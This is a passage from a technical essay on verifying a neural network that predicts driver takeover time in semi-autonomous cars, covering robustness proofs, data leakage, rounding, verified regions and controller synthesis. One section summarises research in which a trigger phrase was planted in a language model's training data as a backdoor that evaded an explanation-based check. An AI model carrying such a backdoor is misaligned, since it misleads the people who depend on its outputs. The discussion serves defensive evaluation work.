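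Some δ values as low as the observed minimum of 0.00011 are unavoidable. A driver who needs 6.369 seconds and one who needs 6.371 seconds belong in different classes, so even a perfect predictor would have inputs very close to a boundary. The minimum also falls as the number of inputs grows. If the values were independent and spread evenly between zero and twice their average, the smallest of 2,500 would be about 0.00002, about a fifth of the observed minimum. An engineer would learn more from the share of inputs whose δ is below the sensor error than from the minimum.

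The small values for "slow" to "fast" are more worrying. If the names refer to the outermost of the five classes, three others lie between them in time, so "slow" and "fast" inputs should never be close together. The network's five scores have no built-in order, and nothing in its structure keeps these inputs apart. A network that predicted the time in seconds would have to pass through all the times in between. Dropping from 6.37 to 1.61 seconds within a change of 0.0013 units would require a slope of about 3,700 seconds per unit, which a bound on the slope could rule out.

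### Inputs that the proofs cover and inputs that they leave out

A network can pass every robustness test by ignoring its input. If it always predicts "slow", δ is infinite everywhere, but with five equally common classes it is right only 20% of the time. A change to the network that raises δ is therefore an improvement only if accuracy on new drivers doesn't fall.

The tested region also contains inputs that can't exist. Lane type is a category that the software stores as a number, but the verifier varies it continuously, as it would a speed. If a feature has two equally common values, stored as 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 0.5 and the two values are two standardised units apart. A change of 0.0265 in lane type then has no physical meaning, yet it may help to produce a counterexample. A camera can mistake one type for the other, but this change is about 75 times as large as the average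 δ, so the proofs don't cover it. The solution is to hold lane type at each of its possible values in turn and run the verifier separately for each one.

Correlated eye-tracking features cause a similar problem, because a δ found by changing one of them alone can be too low or too high. Consider a network that uses the difference between two pupil readings, with the margin

m = 0.3 + 5·(left − right)

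Lowering the left reading by 0.06 brings the margin to zero, so δ for that feature is 0.06. But if poor light makes both readings wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel and the class never changes. If the margin were instead m = 0.3 − left − right, the single-feature δ would be 0.3, but a shared error of 0.15 would bring it to zero. The engineer could estimate from recorded data how far related readings can differ, and add those limits to the query.

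Sensor dropouts are a more common danger than either of these. Pakdamanian and colleagues filled in missing values with the feature's mean, which is zero in standardised units. If a car did the same, a driver whose pupil diameter was 1.5 standard deviations above average would appear to have average pupils whenever the eye tracker lost the signal. That jump of 1.5 units is far outside a region with a radius of 0.0265. The engineer can check the effect without a verifier by setting each group of features to zero at every recorded input and counting how often the class changes.

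Finally, δ depends on how the designer scales each feature. Suppose one feature is spread evenly over its range and has a δ of 0.3 standard deviations. Another has a few extreme values, which make its range ten standard deviations wide, and a δ of 0.5 standard deviations. The first is more sensitive in standardised units, but the second is more sensitive relative to its range, because its δ is 5% of that range, compared with 8.7% for the first. Features are even harder to compare when they are scaled in different ways. In DeepTake, Pakdamanian and colleagues standardised most features but rescaled the pulse signal, from which they extracted the heart-rate features, by its minimum and maximum.

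### Proofs over real numbers and calculations in a car

Rounding can also undermine a correct proof once the network runs in a car, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, a computer keeps about seven significant digits. An extreme network shows what can go wrong:

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

For x between 0.25 and 0.75, y equals x in exact arithmetic, so a verifier could correctly prove that y is never below 0.25. But in single precision, adding such a small x to 16,777,216 leaves that number unchanged, and the computer outputs zero.

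Training is unlikely to produce constants this large in the takeover-time predictor. If its scores are around 10, single precision rounds them to about a millionth, and the errors from 50 hidden neurons should remain small. They could still affect the inputs closest to a boundary. The 2026 verification competition used a tolerance of 0.0001, which suggests that score differences around that size need care. The scores of the two leading classes may differ by about that much at the input with a δ of 0.00011.

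Converting the network to 8-bit numbers, which engineers often do to save memory and power, would be a greater risk. If 256 steps cover inputs from −4 to 4 standardised units, rounding can move a feature by almost 0.016 units, more than half the average δ. Rounding the weights also creates a different network, which needs its own proof. The engineer should verify the version of the network that the car will run, using a tool that accounts for its rounding.

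### Possible copies in the test data

The figure of about 86% for the predictor's accuracy may be too high. Grese, Păsăreanu and Pakdamanian describe adding examples to the rarer classes before dividing the data at random into training and test sets. If they did this by copying examples, many examples would have appeared in both sets. With 15% of the data in the test set, there is an 85% chance that a test example's only copy is in the training set. If the example has four copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set is over 99.9%. A network that had memorised its training examples would get these cases right.

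The time windows also overlap. Two ten-second windows that start one second apart share nine seconds of data, so a random split can put one in the training set and its near-copy in the test set. The order of the steps the paper describes suggests that this happened, but the paper doesn't report it. Searching the data for near-copies would show whether it did.

DeepTake had more protection, at least in its cross-validation, which kept each participant's data in one group. It's less clear whether the random split into training, validation and test data also followed this rule. If it did, the test set contained only two or three of the 17 drivers, so the test accuracy is weak evidence about drivers in general. The researchers could train the takeover-time predictor 17 times, leaving out a different driver for testing each time. The network is small, so this would take little computing time.

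Memorisation could also affect the robustness results. A network that has to fit many individual examples may need irregular class boundaries that pass close to many inputs. The low values of δ may therefore result partly from how the researchers prepared the data. Comparing δ for drivers in the training set with δ for drivers outside it would help to test this.

### Retraining on counterexamples

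The verification side has reasonable replies to several of these objections. A badly chosen region is a fault in the query, which the engineer can correct. As for the data, the asymmetric test did find a problem with them. Grese and Pasareanu also recommend using counterexamples to improve the network:

1. Collect the counterexamples that the verifier returns.
2. Create more examples like them, and give each one the correct class of the original input.
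3. Add them to the training data and retrain the network.
4. Run the verifier again on the new network.

Retraining on counterexamples works best when each one is a realistic input whose class is clear. Using a counterexample with a lane type of 0.013 means training the network on a road that doesn't exist. Near a true boundary between classes, retraining can't make the network robust at every input. If a slow driver's input and a fast driver's input differ only in one feature, with values of 0.50 and 0.52, no network can classify both correctly and tolerate changes of up to 0.0265 around each, because a change of 0.02 turns one input into the other.

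Retraining wouldn't fully correct the bias in CurrentWheel either. The new examples would make the network less sensitive to leftward steering, but they contain no information about how drivers behave when the obstacle is on the left. Mirrored copies of the recordings, with left and right exchanged in every feature, would be better training data. Using them would still assume that drivers respond equally fast on both sides, which only a new experiment could test.

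To verify larger regions than those around single inputs, Grese and Pasareanu suggest grouping similar inputs that share a class and running the verifier around the centre of each group. This extends the guarantee to more inputs, but only those that resemble the simulator data.

### A theorem about accuracy and changed sensitivity

The bias in CurrentWheel shows that accuracy can miss a fault in how a network uses its inputs. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a general result of this kind. They define a prediction-side certificate as any quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of the inputs, the correct answers and the model's outputs in the certification data. Examples include accuracy and coverage, which is the share of cases in which a set of likely classes includes the correct one.

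Their alternative is to check the model's sensitivity map, the list of slopes of its score in every feature. They average the absolute slopes over a set of reference inputs to get a profile φ, and compare it with the profile φ0 of a trusted model:

F = 1 − D(φ, φ0)

D is the cosine distance, which is zero when the two profiles have the same proportions. The theorem states that for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½, there are two models, f and g, such that:

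- every prediction-side certificate has the same value for both;
- F is 1 for f but at most 1 − β for g;
- g is less accurate than f by at least γ after the data change.

The proof adds a feature v that is zero throughout the certification data. Model f ignores v, while g gives it a large weight. As long as v is zero, the two models produce identical outputs, so nothing calculated from those outputs can distinguish them. Once v becomes 1 for some inputs, g makes mistakes that f doesn't.

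In a simulation with a weight of 8 on v, both models had an accuracy of 82.4% and a coverage of 88.2%, but F fell from 1 to 0.19 for the altered model. When v became active, that model's accuracy dropped to 40.9%. A second theorem covers features that vary slightly in the certification data. In a check, the gap in coverage stayed below 0.005 until the feature's standard deviation reached 0.1.

The theorem is correct for data sets of any size. It is less surprising than it sounds, since two functions can always agree on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere. Shakhovska and colleagues count certified robustness among the prediction-side guarantees the theorem covers, but this doesn't follow from their definition. A verifier uses the network's weights and covers inputs that never occur in the data, including those where v is not zero.

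This is easy to check on the small network used throughout, whose margin is m = 1 − ReLU(x1) − 3·ReLU(x2 − 0.7). We add a feature v that can lie between 0 and 1 but is always 0 in the data, and compare two altered versions of the network with the original at the input (0.5, 0.5, 0).

| Check | Original: m | Altered: m − 2v | Altered: m − 20·ReLU(v − 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the data | – | same as original | same as original |
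| Slope in v at the input | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Locally robust up to 0.25 | yes | no | yes |
| δ for v over its full range | infinite | 0.25 | 0.925 |

A local robustness check detects the first alteration, which is the kind used in the proof. Both this check and the slope at the input miss the second, because v has no effect until it exceeds 0.9. Only a check of v over its full range finds both. A sensitivity map can also miss the hidden effect unless its reference inputs include the values at which the effect appears.

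Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare phrase in some of a language model's training examples for one class, so that adding the phrase to other texts would later make the model predict that class. When 20% of the class's training examples contained the phrase, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, while coverage on clean data hardly changed. Their explanation check also used clean texts and missed the attack, which they report as a limit of the method.

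In a similar attack on a simpler text classifier, the explanation profile did move away from the trusted profile as the attack grew stronger. The distance between them, S = 1 − F, rose from 0.098 to 0.177 as attack success rose from 28% to 88%. But the study's own limit for S is 0.20, so even the most heavily manipulated model would have passed. S had a correlation of 0.79 with attack success, and accuracy on similarly altered data had a correlation of about 0.80, although a user would probably have taken the rise in accuracy for an improvement.

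Shakhovska and colleagues also conclude that detecting such a fault requires access to the model's internals. The theorem proves this only for someone limited to the certification data. A tester who can run the model on new inputs may find the fault by setting v to 1, without access to the weights. With many features and an unknown trigger, the search could take a very long time, whereas a verifier can rule out a trigger throughout a region.

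A feature like v can arise without an attacker. Suppose a designer adds a rain sensor to a network trained in this simulator, where the weather was always sunny. Subtracting the mean turns the sensor's reading into zero in every training example. Ordinary training adjusts a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the sensor's weights keep their random starting values. Rain could then shift the predicted takeover time in an arbitrary direction, even though every test on simulator data went well. To catch this, an engineer can have the verifier vary each feature over its sensor's full range instead of a small distance around the recorded values. But if no input measures rain, querying the network can't show how rain would affect the driver.

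## How the results are used in controllers and safety cases

A proof about the takeover-time predictor can help a driver only if the car can check, while it is moving, whether the proof covers the current input. Running a verifier on each new input could take too long. Grese and Pasareanu suggest doing the proofs in advance and giving a safety controller a searchable set of the verified regions. The controller could then rely more on a prediction when the input lies inside one of them.

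Proofs around single recorded inputs cover too little space for this purpose, because a new driver's input will rarely fall that close to a recorded one. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to find larger regions by first grouping similar inputs.

### Label-guided clustering

Ordinary k-means clustering divides data into k groups by distance alone. It starts with k random centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A group may then contain both slow and fast drivers. The label-guided version keeps splitting such groups:

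1. Set k to the number of classes and run k-means on all the inputs whose correct class is known.
2. If a cluster contains more than one class, run k-means again inside it, with k equal to the number of classes it contains.
3. Repeat until every cluster contains a single class.

Each cluster has a centre and a radius, and Gopinath's team expects every input within that radius to belong to the cluster's class. They set the radius to the average distance of the cluster's inputs from the centre, because the largest distance could reach into areas where the true class changes. The verifier then checks the other classes, starting with the one that scores highest at the centre, because that class is the most likely to produce a counterexample quickly.

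The researchers tried this on one of the networks for avoiding collisions between drones. They grouped about 2.66 million labelled inputs into clusters, 7,100 of which had more than one member, and ran Reluplex on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each. Reluplex proved 18 of them safe against every rival class and found counterexamples in six. The network's developers advised that a counterexample was more likely to be a real error if it had the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. With those three features fixed, two of the six clusters had no counterexamples left. The developers accepted the counterexamples in the other four as real errors but considered them unimportant borderline cases.

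Grese, Păsăreanu and Pakdamanian applied label-guided clustering to the takeover-time predictor. They searched for how large a perturbation each cluster's centre could withstand, rather than testing a radius chosen beforehand. They obtained 5,654 regions covering about 88% of the data. A deployed controller would check whether a new input lies in a verified region whose label matches the network's prediction.

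Coverage is 88% on the recorded data and would probably be lower for a new driver. The simulator experiment had only 765 takeover requests, so there are more than seven regions per request, and many regions may contain just a few seconds of one person's data. To estimate coverage for new drivers, the researchers could build the regions from 16 participants' data and count how many of the 17th participant's inputs fall inside them.

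Another difficulty is that the centre of a cluster is an average, which may not be a possible input. If a cluster includes two lane types, for example, its centre lies somewhere between them. The network may also assign the centre to a different class from the rest of the cluster, in which case there is no region around it to verify. This may explain why some regions had a verified radius of zero. After the Safe-SCAD researchers improved the clustering, the number of such regions fell from 464 to 116. This is progress, although a region with a tiny radius is hardly more useful than one with a radius of zero.

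### The error in the verified radius

The verifier proves that the class is constant in a box, where every feature may differ from the centre by up to ε. The paper on the takeover-time predictor reports the verified radius as the distance from the centre to a corner of that box:

r = √(ε² + … + ε²) = ε·√n

With 25 features, r is 5ε. Grese and Pasareanu describe the guarantee as covering every input closer to the centre than the verified radius. If closeness means straight-line distance, this doesn't follow from the proof. The corners are the points of the box farthest from its centre, so a ball that reaches them extends beyond the box on every side.

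The guarantee can fail for the two-feature network used throughout, whose margin is m = 1 − ReLU(x1) − 3·ReLU(x2 − 0.7). We take (0.5, 0.5) as the centre and ε = 0.27. The lowest margin in the box is 0.02, at (0.77, 0.77), so the network predicts "slow" everywhere in the box. The reported radius is the distance from the centre to that corner, 0.27 × √2, or about 0.382. The input (0.5, 0.87) is within that radius, at a distance of 0.37, but its margin is −0.01, so the network predicts "fast".

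In two dimensions, about 36% of the ball lies outside the box. With 25 features, the ball has about 8.5 million times the volume of the box. A single feature could then differ from the centre by almost 5ε, but the verifier has checked differences only up to ε.

The proofs for the boxes are still valid, and the predictor may well give the same class in much of the extra space. But nobody has proved that it does. There are two simple repairs:

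- Use ε as the radius. A ball of radius ε fits inside the box.
- Test for the box directly, by checking that no feature differs from the centre by more than ε.

The box test is much better because it covers the whole region that the verifier has proved, whereas a ball of radius ε leaves out almost all of a 25-dimensional box. It is also fast, since comparing 25 features with 5,654 centres takes at most 141,350 comparisons, or about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. The 88% coverage figure should be checked with the same test, by counting the recorded inputs that lie inside the proved boxes.

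Gopinath and colleagues had a similar mismatch between their clusters and their proofs, but handled it safely. They formed the drone clusters using straight-line distance, which Reluplex can't express, so for the proofs they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes in all the features. Changes of 3 and 4 have a straight-line distance of 5 and a Manhattan distance of 7. The Manhattan region is therefore a diamond that fits inside the ball of the same radius. The paper prints the inequality between the two distances the wrong way round, but it correctly limits its guarantee to the part of the cluster that the verifier checked. This makes the guarantee much narrower, since with five features the diamond fills only about 5% of the ball.

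### Sensor errors and wrong labels

Inside a correctly proved box, the network always predicts the same class. If its prediction there differs from the region's label, there is an error, such as a stored box that is too large or a different version of the network running in the car. The controller can therefore check its own data by comparing the prediction with the label, which takes little computation. With the oversized ball, a mismatch could also occur in normal use, as it would at (0.5, 0.87).

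The lookup needs a further correction for sensor errors. Suppose a sensor can be off by 0.1 and the box has a half-width of 0.27. A reading 0.25 from the centre lies inside the box, but the true value may be 0.35 away, which is outside it. To be sure that the error hasn't changed the predicted class, the controller should accept only readings within 0.17 of the centre. If the sensor error is larger than the half-width, no reading qualifies. This could rule out many of the predictor's regions, because the safe changes around individual inputs are so small.

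Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster and the network can agree on the wrong class if the training data are unrepresentative. In the simulator, every obstacle was on the right, so a region built from those data could be verified and still give the controller the wrong class for a driver avoiding an obstacle on the left.

### A controller that alerts the driver

The Safe-SCAD project wanted to use the predictions to keep the driver attentive before any takeover was necessary. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, describe a system that rates the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, based on the car's speed and the predicted takeover time and quality. They planned to lower the rating whenever the input lay outside the regions that a verifier had found to be robust.

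This use of incomplete proofs is sensible because an unverified prediction leads to more caution, but it also produces more alerts. If 12% of inputs were outside the regions, as in the recorded data, the car would not rely on about one prediction in eight, and a driver who keeps getting needless alerts may start to ignore them.

A controller decides which alerts to switch on and whether to slow the car down. It acts when the driver's attention level changes, and a timer makes it try again if the driver remains less than fully attentive. The researchers wanted to balance risk, nuisance to the driver, and progress of the journey. In their example, the controller can combine two alerts and two speed levels in eight ways. It must choose one of these combinations for each of 16 situations, so there are 8¹⁶ possible controllers, or about 280 trillion.

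There are too many possible controllers for a computer to try in a reasonable time, so the researchers use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far. For each candidate, a probabilistic model checker calculates the expected risk, nuisance and progress from a Markov model, a set of states with given rates of moving from one to another. The algorithm looks for Pareto-optimal controllers, for which no alternative is better on one of the three quantities without being worse on another.

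These calculations are only as accurate as the rates in the model. The controller's own reaction time is easy to measure, but Calinescu and his co-authors say it is much harder to determine how quickly drivers gain and lose attention under each combination of alerts. If the model overestimates the effect of a vibrating seat, the search may choose a controller that relies too heavily on that alert.

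The three researchers also argue that DeepTake is accurate enough for this system because the car must be able to keep itself safe anyway, by stopping if necessary. They cite a British consultation document that proposed giving an inattentive driver 15 seconds to respond before the car stops. If they are right, the car's ability to stop provides most of the safety and the predictor mainly reduces unnecessary stops in a motorway lane, so the proofs about the predictor matter less than they would in a car that depended on the driver.

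### Calibrated confidence

A network's scores offer another measure of confidence. Software usually converts them into percentages, but these are often too high. Temperature scaling corrects them by dividing every score z by a constant T:

pi = exp(zi/T) / Σ exp(zj/T)

The engineer chooses T using data not used to train the network, so that, for example, predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a confidence of 88% with T = 1 and 73% with T = 2.

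Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same positive number, which never changes which score is highest, so it has no effect on the predicted class, δ or any verified region. A confident prediction can still change after a small perturbation if the scores are steep near that input, so it makes sense to use both confidence and the verification results.

### DeepDECS

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that combines verification results. The paper uses "verification" for any yes-or-no check that suggests whether a prediction is likely to be correct and is fast enough to run during operation. One of its checks requires a calibrated confidence of at least 80%. Another uses a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant to test for local robustness up to a Euclidean distance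 of 0.05. Of these two, only the robustness check is a proof in the sense used so far.

The method has four steps:

1. Apply the checks to every input in the test data, and group the inputs by the results. With n checks there are 2ⁿ groups.
2. For each group v, make a confusion matrix Cv. Its entry Cv[k, k′] is the number of inputs that belong to class k and that the network assigns to class k′.
3. Divide each entry by the number of test inputs of class k in all the groups together:

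   p(k, k′, v) = Cv[k, k′] / Nk

4. Add these probabilities to a Markov model of the whole system, and search for controllers that meet the safety requirements in that model.

The paper illustrates the method with a robot that uses a network to predict whether it is about to collide with another moving machine. The robot can then continue or wait. These are the results for 49,000 test inputs, with the confidence threshold as the only check:

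| True situation | Check | Predicted "collision" | Predicted "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision course | passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| collision course | failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| clear | passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| clear | failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

Predictions that passed the check were right 95% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest. Of the 5,621 inputs with a collision course, predictions that passed the check missed 180 and those that failed it missed 353, which gives missed-collision probabilities of about 0.032 and 0.063.

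The published example gives different values because it divides by the totals within each group, contrary to the paper's formula. For the first of these probabilities, it divides by 2,482 and gets 0.07. As a result, the four probabilities for each true situation add up to 2 instead of 1. The error may be only in the example, but it would matter in a controller. If the robot is on a collision course in a quarter of its encounters, as the paper's model assumes, the correct probabilities imply that a prediction of "clear" that fails the check is wrong 9.6% of the time, while the example's values give 6.9%.

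To see how a controller can use the check, suppose the robot waits and tries again until its rule allows it to continue. If each attempt is independent, two simple rules give the following results:

| Rule | Chance of a collision course when the robot continues | Average number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| Continue after any "clear" | 3.9% | 0.65 |
| Continue only after a "clear" that passes the check | 1.8% | 1.26 |

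The stricter rule halves the risk but nearly doubles the waiting, so an engineer has to decide how much delay is acceptable. A controller can also mix the two rules, for instance by continuing after half of the doubtful predictions.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse, because a controller can always ignore the check's result. They also prove that no controller with an imperfect network can do better than the best one with perfect perception. So if even perfect perception can't meet a requirement, improving the network won't help, and the engineer has to change something else, such as the robot's speed.

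The team tested DeepDECS in simulations of the robot and of a system for keeping drivers attentive, which the University of York calls a proof of concept. The driver system's controller issues visual, acoustic or vibrating alerts based on the network's predictions and the results of the checks.

### Test data and real operation

DeepDECS guarantees that the controller meets its requirements in the Markov model. The guarantee applies to a real car only if the test data is a representative sample of what the car will encounter. The paper states this assumption and justifies the formula by the law of large numbers, which applies as the number of test inputs grows without limit.

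With 49,000 inputs, random error in the robot's probabilities is small. The takeover-time predictor would need 100 probabilities for two checks and five classes, but its test set may contain only about 115 requests. If 20 predictions of "fast" passed both checks and were all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises some related methods for lacking guarantees that hold for finite samples. DeepDECS would need a similar guarantee, such as an upper confidence limit on each probability, before an engineer could rely on it with so few drivers.

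The formula still works if the true classes are more or less common in operation than in the test data, because it calculates the probabilities separately for each class. Only 11% of the robot's test inputs had a collision course, but the model could assume a rate of 25% without new tests. The formula can't correct for changes within a class. If slow drivers on real roads look different from slow drivers in the simulator, the simulator's confusion matrix no longer applies.

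*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly solves this problem by estimating the network's errors separately for each environmental condition. Suppose a network misses 1% of slow drivers by day and 10% at night, and a tenth of the test data comes from night driving. The overall miss rate of 1.9% would greatly understate the risk of a miss at night. Separate estimates would reveal the difference, but only for conditions that the researchers have thought of and collected data on.

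The Markov model in DeepDECS also draws a new prediction error at each step, independently of earlier errors in the same situation. This is unrealistic for a driver, because successive time windows overlap, so if the first prediction is wrong, the second probably is too. If a network has a 10% chance of wrongly rating a slow driver as fast, two independent predictions would both be wrong 1% of the time, but with overlapping windows the chance may be close to 10%. A controller that relies on the second prediction to correct the first would then be less safe than the model suggests. Engineers could measure this effect by comparing successive predictions for the same driver.

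Each new version of the network requires new probabilities and new proofs. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS so that the system generates a new controller after an update. This keeps the controller consistent with the network but still requires suitable test data for the new version.

### Proofs in a safety case

Before a car goes on sale, its maker has to persuade others that it is safe, usually with a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Several standards and guidelines now cover evidence about neural networks.

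ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard closest to the methods described here. It explains how to use formal methods to assess a network's robustness, including its stability (whether the output stays the same within a region) and its sensitivity. An engineer could follow it when planning a search for δ, but would still need to decide which perturbations matter on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and addresses the safety of the whole vehicle. It calls for an assurance argument, in which a robustness proof could be one piece of evidence. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning has applicants verify that a trained model is stable and, separately, that it is robust in adverse conditions.

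Researchers differ in how much they expect such proofs to achieve. Grese and Pasareanu present them as a way to better guarantee the safety of networks in critical applications. Calinescu and colleagues write that methods for verifying networks can't establish the properties of a whole system, because they focus on changes to the network's inputs. The University of York's *Demonstrator project publishes new method for assuring safety of autonomous systems* makes the same point, and adds that established methods for verifying ordinary software can't establish those properties either.

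These positions are compatible, and Păsăreanu is an author of both the guidance and the DeepDECS paper. A proof can settle a narrow claim more firmly than any test, but a safety case for the driver-alert system needs many other claims as well:

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Sensor errors stay below a stated limit | tests of the sensors, including old and dirty ones |
| Errors below that limit can't change the predicted class in certain regions | a verifier's proof |
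| The predicted class in those regions is usually correct | data from new drivers |
| Most inputs on the road fall in those regions | recordings from real cars |
| Alerts make inattentive drivers attentive in time | trials with drivers |
| The car stops safely if the driver doesn't respond | tests of the vehicle |

How much the proof matters depends on the rest of the system. Suppose the predictor fails to recognise a slow driver in 5% of handovers, and the automatic stop fails in 1 in 1,000 of those cases. Both then fail in 1 in 20,000 handovers. Halving either failure rate would halve the combined rate, so the maker might do better to improve the brakes than to verify more regions. This calculation assumes that the stop is no more likely to fail when the predictor does. If bright sunlight can blind both the eye tracker and the camera that detects obstacles, the combined rate may be much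 higher, and a proof about the predictor alone would not reveal it.
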